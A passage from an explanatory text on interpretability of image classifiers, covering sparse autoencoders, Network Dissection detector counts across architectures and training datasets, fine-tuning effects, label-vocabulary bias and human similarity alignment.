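Net2Vec needs a list of concepts with labelled images, so it cannot discover a feature that nobody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder can. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. In a common version, it turns a list of activations $\mathbf{h}$ into features $\mathbf{f}$, and then turns those back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$:

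$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d.$$

Training reduces

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder uses as few of them as it can, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The three formulas for dog, wheel and brick are a tiny autoencoder of this kind, with three features for two units. To reconstruct the activations, the dog feature adds 1 to unit 1, the wheel feature adds 1 to unit 2, and the brick feature adds 1 to both. But an autoencoder can reconstruct a layer without error and still activate the wrong features. When a dog and a wheel appear together, the brick feature alone reconstructs the activations perfectly, at half the penalty of using two features.

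GoogLeNet, which interpretability researchers often call InceptionV1, was one of the early image classifiers they studied with this method. They had already studied a family of its units that respond to curves, but the family had gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on early layers and found more curve detectors, which fill some of these gaps and are not apparent from single units. The autoencoders also split some units that respond to unrelated things into features with more consistent meanings.

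In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied later layers. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the $k$ strongest features instead of penalising all of them. Bozoukov also made the encoder and decoder share their weights, which reduces the reconstruction error and the number of dead features (those that never become active). Bozoukov found from these features that the 5×5 branch specialises in particular kinds of pattern in all five Inception modules from inception_4a to inception_4e, and that the 1×1 branch does so in two of them.

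Bozoukov also cites earlier success with sparse autoencoders in inception_5b, the layer in which Network Dissection counted GoogLeNet's detectors. At least some of the layer's units that respond to unrelated things therefore contain interpretable features, which the count of unique detectors can miss.

Counting autoencoder features instead of units would allow a fair comparison only if the number of features, or the quality of the reconstruction, were the same for all five networks. The researcher decides how many features an autoencoder has, so a larger autoencoder could produce a higher count from the same layer. Results from GoogLeNet alone cannot show whether VGG-16 or ResNet-152 has as many features that a count of units would miss. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) still describes the use of sparse autoencoders in vision models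 as limited, in contrast to their use in language models.

### Do different networks learn the same features?

If two networks learn much the same features, a difference in their detector counts is more likely to reflect how they store those features. Some evidence suggests that networks of the same design do learn much the same features. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 study of convergent learning by Li and others, which found that many units in networks with different random starting weights converged to the same set of representations. The AlexNets that Zhou and colleagues retrained from new starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, which fits this finding.

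Different designs are harder to compare because their layers have different numbers of units, and there is no obvious way to pair the units. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this problem by comparing relations between concepts. The weights for each concept form a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similarly a network represents the two concepts. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In AlexNet's conv5, the outlining weights for "dog" had a cosine of 0.81 with those for "cat" and 0.73 with those for "horse".

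Doing this for every pair of concepts gives a square table with the same number of rows for every network, whatever its width. If $S^{A}$ and $S^{B}$ are the tables for two networks, the distance between them is

$$D = \sum_{i,j} \left(S^{A}_{ij} - S^{B}_{ij}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the cosine between dog and cat is 0.8 in one network and 0.7 in another, and the cosine between dog and car is 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Each pair then adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the distance, or 0.02 if the sum counts each pair in both orders.

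Fong and Vedaldi compared 11 networks in this way, using 501 concepts. In the recognition task, two networks differed markedly from the rest. Both were AlexNets trained without human labels, one by tracking objects in videos and the other from sound. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet did not stand out, although their designs differ considerably from AlexNet's. This suggests that AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet organise concepts in broadly similar ways when trained on labelled images.

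The comparison covers only concepts that Fong and Vedaldi chose in advance, and a pattern shared across networks could partly reflect the images. "Headboard" and "bedroom" have a cosine similarity of 0.90 in AlexNet, presumably because the two appear in the same photographs. Any network that can recognise both would probably place them close together.

### Do networks with more detectors transfer better?

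If the number of unique detectors reflects how much a layer represents, a layer with more of them should also be more useful for new tasks. Results from Zhou and colleagues seem to support this. They found a positive correlation between the number of unique object detectors and accuracy on three new image collections, two of scenes and one of objects. Bau and colleagues found the same correlation on photographs of 40 human actions, such as fishing and gardening.

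These tests used a linear classifier, which can combine all the units as a probe does, so the correlation suggests that layers with more unique detectors do tend to contain more usable information. But the networks trained with and without human labels form two separate clusters, and two clusters can produce a strong correlation by themselves. These made-up numbers show how:

| Network | Training | Unique object detectors | Accuracy on the new task |
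|---|---|---|---|
| A | without labels | 5 | 30% |
| B | without labels | 10 | 30% |
| C | with labels | 50 | 60% |
| D | with labels | 80 | 60% |

The correlation across all four is 0.94, but having more detectors makes no difference within either cluster. A correlation across all networks is therefore poor evidence that, for example, ResNet-152 represents more concepts than VGG-16 because it has more detectors.

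ResNet-152 is also a direct exception. The version trained on ImageNet detected fewer different objects than the one trained on Places365 (75 against 84) but was the best of all the networks at recognising actions. Zhou and colleagues found the same on some object-centred datasets. Networks trained on Places did better on scenes.

Both papers suggest that accuracy depends on the number of concepts a network represents and on how well they suit the new task. A detector for a ski slope adds to the count but does little to distinguish fishing from gardening. Both versions of ResNet-152 have the same depth, width and layer design, so none of these can explain the difference between them.

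## Does the training data matter more than the architecture?

Architecture matters more in the only comparison with exact numbers. ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet detects 75 different objects, while AlexNet trained on Places365 detects only 40, even though training on Places generally leads to more unique detectors. But much of ResNet's lead may come from its width. If the two networks had the same number of units, training data might matter about as much as the remaining differences in architecture.

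### Five networks and two datasets

Bau and colleagues published a dissection report for each of the ten combinations of five networks and two datasets, ImageNet and Places365. Both 2017 papers conclude from their charts that training on Places produces more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. The workshop paper by Zhou and colleagues gives exact counts for only four of the ten combinations, and only for objects, but these include the networks at the top and bottom of the ranking.

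| Different objects detected | ImageNet | Places365 | Places365 ÷ ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21 | 40 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 75 | 84 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-152 ÷ AlexNet | 3.6 | 2.1 | |

Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-152 multiplies the number of objects by 3.6 or 2.1, depending on the training data. Replacing ImageNet with Places365 multiplies it by 1.9 or 1.1, depending on the network. On average (geometric mean), changing the architecture multiplies the number by 2.7, and changing the data multiplies it by 1.5.

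AlexNet and ResNet-152 are the furthest apart in the ranking, so other pairs of networks probably differ less. The training data could easily matter more than the choice between, for example, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

The architecture effect also includes width. By the earlier estimate, a ResNet-152 cut down to AlexNet's 256 units would detect between 40 and 59 objects with either dataset. The average effect of the architecture would then be between

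$$\sqrt{\frac{40}{40} \times \frac{40}{21}} \approx 1.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{59}{40} \times \frac{59}{21}} \approx 2.0,$$

while the average effect of the data would be about 1.4. This is as rough as the estimate behind it.

#### A reversal in ResNet-152

Zhou and colleagues write that training on scenes produces more object detectors when the architecture stays the same. This holds for AlexNet, which has 81 object detectors when trained on Places365 and 49 when trained on ImageNet, counting detectors for the same object separately. Counted the same way, ResNet-152 has fewer when trained on Places365 (774) than on ImageNet (858). Places365 gives ResNet-152 more detectors only if each object is counted once.

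Training on Places365 seems to give more varied detectors than training on ImageNet. ResNet's 774 detectors from Places365 cover nine more objects than its 858 from ImageNet, and AlexNet shows the same tendency. AlexNet has 81 detectors covering 40 objects when trained on Places365, but 49 covering only 21 when trained on ImageNet. The chance model fits the Places365 result with a pool of 50 equally likely objects. With the same pool, 49 detectors would cover about 31 objects. Having fewer detectors thus explains about half of the gap between 40 and 21, and a narrower range of objects explains the rest.

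Dogs account for some of the difference in variety. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and both networks trained on ImageNet have more detectors for dogs than for anything else. The chart's scale suggests that more than 100 of ResNet's 858 object detectors are for dogs. Some of these units may respond to particular breeds, but Broden has a single label for all dogs, so together they count as one unique detector.

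### What differs between ImageNet and Places?

On their project page, Bau and colleagues rank three training sets by the number of unique detectors in networks trained on them, with Places365 first, Places205 second and ImageNet last. Ranking the sets by number of images or by number of classes gives a different order.

| | ImageNet | Places205 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 1.6 million |
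| Classes | 1,000 | 205 | 365 |
| Images per class, on average | 1,200 | 11,700 | 4,400 |
| Rank by unique detectors | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Training on Places205 produces fewer unique detectors than training on Places365, even though Places205 has 50% more images. Training on ImageNet produces the fewest, even though it has by far the most classes. Dataset size could still have some effect, but what the photographs show and what the labels distinguish probably matter more.

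Bau and colleagues suggest that object detectors help more with classifying scenes than with classifying objects because one scene contains several objects. A network can tell a kitchen from a living room by a stove, a sink or a sofa, so it benefits from a unit for each. To tell a terrier from a spaniel, it needs to compare coats and ears, so detectors for objects like sofas would be of little use.

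The idea comes from the 2014 study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. In that study, the objects detected by the most units were mainly those that best identified a kind of scene, as this explanation predicts. The labels in Places don't include those objects, so the network must have learned to detect them because they helped it classify scenes.

### Photographs, labels and objectives

Training data consists of photographs and any labels attached to them, and the objective is what the network has to do with them. A photograph of a dog on a sofa could be labelled "Labrador" in one dataset, labelled "living room" in another, and captioned "a dog sleeping on a sofa" in a third. A network could also learn from the photograph without a label, for example by restoring the colour to a grey copy. Different features would be useful in each of these four cases, even though the photograph is the same.

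Researchers have compared networks that differ in some of these respects:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and Places, trained from scratch | design, objective | photographs, labels |
| Classifying ImageNet and colouring it in | photographs, most of the design | labels, objective |
| Classifying images and predicting sound | most of the design | photographs, labels, objective |
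| Retraining from new random weights | everything else | chance |
| Fine-tuning on the other dataset | design, starting weights | photographs, labels |

None of these comparisons changes only the photographs or only the labels. An experiment could change only the labels by giving every photograph in one collection two labels, one for its main object and one for its kind of scene, and training the same architecture once on each set of labels. If the version trained on scene labels still had more unique detectors, the photographs could not be the reason.

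### AlexNet trained without human labels

In self-supervised learning, the right answers come from the data itself. A network might have to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, or predict the sound that goes with a video frame. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 such networks, 11 using AlexNet or a close variant and one using VGG. The networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none had nearly as many unique detectors as networks trained on ImageNet or Places labels.

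Exact counts are available for some of these networks. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is the dissection report for the AlexNet that learned to predict sound. Two others learned from camera movement. MIT CSAIL's *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* reports on the one called "moving", and its *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* reports on "egomotion". These reports list objects before other kinds of concept, so the object detectors are easy to count.

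| Training of AlexNet | Detectors | Different concepts | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places205 labels | 99 | 61 | – | – |
| Places365 labels | – | – | 81 | 40 |
| ImageNet labels | – | – | 49 | 21 |
| Sound | 48 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
| Moving | 60 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Egomotion | 37 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

All six networks have 256 units in the measured layer, so width cannot explain the differences. Their architectures are nearly identical, yet the number of objects ranges from 1 to 40, a far larger range than between AlexNet and ResNet-152 trained on the same labels. Whether training data matters more than architecture therefore depends on how much the training differs. Architecture matters more than the choice between two labelled datasets, but less than the choice between labels and these early self-supervised tasks.

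The moving network has more detectors than the sound network but detects fewer distinct concepts, because many of its units detect the same concepts as others. At least ten have the texture label "lined", and five of its nine object detectors are for the sky. The egomotion network has nine units for the texture "veined", and the only object it detects is also the sky.

#### Are texture labels easier to get?

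The scoring rule may inflate the number of texture detectors. If a unit's entire mask fell on Broden's texture images, it would cover about 4.5% of their pixels, as calculated earlier. An average texture fills about 2.1% of these images, so the unit would reach an IoU of 0.04 with 5.6% of its mask on one texture. That is less than three times the share expected by chance. To reach the same IoU for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit needs about fifteen times the share expected by chance, according to the earlier calculation.

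This is an extreme case, but networks that respond mainly to stripes and grids would come closer to it than ones that respond to sofas. Many texture detectors also score well above the minimum. The best "lined" unit in the moving network has an IoU of 0.14, about as high as many object detectors in ResNet-152. So the texture detectors are probably not just a product of the scoring, though the count may be too high.

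#### What each task requires

The self-supervised networks also differ from one another in ways that fit their tasks. The sound network has two detectors for cars, two for heads and one for hair, which fits its task because cars and people make characteristic sounds. The puzzle network has some detectors for objects and parts, which would help it arrange the pieces.

The network that learned to colour in grey images has almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that units represent the concepts needed for the task, but a network might well need colour units to predict colours. A simpler explanation is that the input images are grey, so they don't show whether a car is red or blue. The network can learn that grass is usually green, but a unit that does so responds to grass, and Network Dissection would label it "grass".

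The colouring and puzzle networks give the best evidence about the effect of labels, because they were trained on ImageNet photographs without the class labels. Since the photographs are the same as in supervised training, these networks' lack of object detectors must come from the missing labels, the different objective or small changes to the design. The sound network was trained on video, so its low count of object detectors could also come from the different images.

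Counting single units exaggerates how much less these networks represent, as Fong and Vedaldi showed with combinations of units. The tasks are also old, and self-supervised networks have improved greatly since 2017, so we can't tell from these counts how many detectors a recent one would have. The 2026 human study of transformers included two recent self-supervised networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3, but it tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than single units.

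#### Training on captions

Captions give more information about a photograph than a single class label does. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch to help caption photographs from COCO, a collection with five human-written captions per photograph. They fed the output of its last convolutional layer into an LSTM, which generates a sentence word by word, and trained the two networks together.

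Many object detectors emerged in the ResNet18 trained on captions, so object detectors do not depend on classification as the objective. Captions usually name the objects in a picture, so the network needs to recognise them. The result does not show whether captions are better or worse than class labels, because no ResNet18 was trained on class labels for comparison, and none of the other networks were trained on COCO's photographs.

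### How much do the counts vary by chance?

As described earlier, the counts and accuracy hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet from new random weights. The differences between datasets are therefore unlikely to come from random variation between training runs.

Once a network has trained for long enough, training it longer also makes little difference. Doubling the number of steps only changed the Places205 AlexNet's count from 64 concepts to 61, according to the MIT CSAIL reports mentioned earlier. By comparison, switching AlexNet from ImageNet to Places365 adds 19 objects. ResNet-152's gain of nine is less certain, since nobody has published repeated runs of that network.

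A middle layer of AlexNet also seems to depend less on the mix of photographs. At conv3, the version trained on Places205 alone has detectors for 38 concepts (MIT CSAIL, *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*), and a version trained on ImageNet and Places together has detectors for 40 (MIT CSAIL, *110/384 units covering 40 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*). This difference is smaller than the one between the two stages of training at conv5. However, both versions learned from Places, so a network trained only on ImageNet could differ more.

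Object and part detectors begin to emerge early in training, after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. That is 2.56 million images, or little more than one pass through Places205. One unit started to detect snowy mountains after 2,446 steps, about a quarter of the way through the first pass.

Some units change their concept during training. Two detected roads before they began detecting cars and airplanes, which often appear on or near paved surfaces. But Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units in this layer generally start as texture or material detectors before becoming object detectors.

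### What happens when a trained network switches datasets?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet trained on ImageNet to classify Places365 images, and another trained on Places365 to classify ImageNet images. The architecture stays the same, so any difference between a network before and after fine-tuning must come from the new data or the additional training.

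The number of different objects changed as the comparison of datasets predicts. It fell at first and then kept rising in the network that switched to Places365, and it declined slowly in the one that switched to ImageNet. The new data is the likely cause, because additional training on the same data barely changed the count in the Places205 network. This is the strongest evidence that the data affects the number of detectors, because it compares the same network before and after its data changed.

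About half the units kept their concept:

| Direction | Units in conv5 with the same concept afterwards | Units with a new concept |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Places365 | 139 of 256 (54%) | 117 |
| Places365 to ImageNet | 135 of 256 (53%) | 121 |

These figures probably overstate how much two separately trained networks would have in common. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so a unit can keep its old concept just because nothing pushes it to change. But the fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch in less time, so the old units were at least compatible with the new task.

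Units that changed often came to detect a new concept using features they already responded to. In the network that switched to Places365, a detector for white dogs became one for waterfalls, with "white" and "crystalline" as its best labels in between. Two other dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. When training switched in the opposite direction, several units became dog detectors, including one that had detected hair.

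Zhou and colleagues also sorted the 117 changed units from the switch to Places365 by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the two concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Only 13 units moved to a similar type of object, whereas 96 moved to something with a similar shape, texture or colour. A unit's label can change completely while the visual pattern it responds to changes much less. The count of unique detectors may therefore overstate the difference between two networks whose units have different labels.

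### Does Broden favour networks trained on Places?

The main objection to the ranking of datasets is that Broden may be closer to Places than to ImageNet. All 468 of its scene labels, and many of its object and part labels, come from ADE, a collection of scenes in which people outlined the objects and their parts. Bolei Zhou and Antonio Torralba helped to create both ADE and Places, and both collections contain many images of rooms, streets and landscapes. A network trained on such scenes might have more detectors only because Broden has more labels for what it has learned.

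Scene labels match the classes of Places most directly, since training a network to classify kitchens encourages a kitchen unit to form. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because the exact counts above exclude scenes and AlexNet still detects almost twice as many objects when trained on Places365.

The object labels are harder to dismiss. A collection of scenes contains many labels for furniture, buildings and parts of landscapes, while ImageNet requires fine distinctions for which Broden often has no labels. This can lower ImageNet's count, as the dog detectors show. Suppose one network has good detectors for 20 kinds of furniture and another has good detectors for 20 breeds of dog. If Broden has a label for each kind of furniture but only "dog" for the breeds, the first network is counted as having 20 unique detectors and the second as having one.

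#### Evidence from other vocabularies

In the 2014 study, people described the units in their own words, so the results did not depend on Broden. Zhou and colleagues cite the study to support their finding that more object detectors emerge in networks trained on places. It is good evidence that Broden did not create the difference in AlexNet. But people may also use broad words, and someone who calls every breed "dog" would merge the same units that Broden merges.

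Transfer tests don't rely on a fixed list of concepts for single units. Networks trained on Places did better on new scene datasets, and those trained on ImageNet did better on an object dataset, so neither gives better features for every task. The number of unique detectors may well also depend on whether the concept vocabulary came from scenes or from single objects.

A more direct test would be to recount the detectors using only the Broden objects and parts that come from the two Pascal collections, which are independent of ADE. If networks trained on Places still detected more of these than networks trained on ImageNet, Broden's reliance on ADE could not explain the Places networks' lead. The networks already exist, so the test would need no new training. Recounting with separate labels for dog breeds would show how much merging the breeds lowers the ImageNet networks' counts in Broden.

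All of this affects comparisons less when the architectures are trained on the same data. Any advantage for scenes applies to all five networks trained on Places365, though it could help one design more than another.

### Data, architecture and human judgements of similarity

In the 2023 human study described earlier, people understood the average unit about equally well in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and in one trained on captioned images with CLIP. By that measure, the training data made little difference.

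Training data matters much more than architecture on a different measure, which is how closely networks match human judgments of similarity. *Human alignment of neural network representations*, published by Lukas Muttenthaler and others in 2023, tests this match. In one task, a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. A network does the same by finding the two objects with the most similar activations and picking the third. If the similarity is 0.8 between a dog and a wolf, 0.2 between the dog and a spoon, and 0.1 between the wolf and the spoon, the network picks the spoon.

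Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's architecture and size had almost no effect on how often it agreed with people, while its training data and objective had a much larger effect. The pattern held for three sets of human judgements. Networks trained on larger and more varied datasets agreed with people more often than those trained on ImageNet alone.

This result concerns whole layers rather than single units. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$ are a layer's activations for two images and $Q$ is a rotation, then

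$$(Q\mathbf{h}_i) \cdot (Q\mathbf{h}_j) = \mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}_j.$$

A rotation doesn't change the dot product of two lists of activations or their lengths, so their cosine similarity stays the same. The rotation that removed 80% of the unique detectors from AlexNet's conv5 would therefore not change any of the layer's choices in the odd-one-out task. So architecture could have a large effect on the number of concept detectors and almost none on agreement with people.
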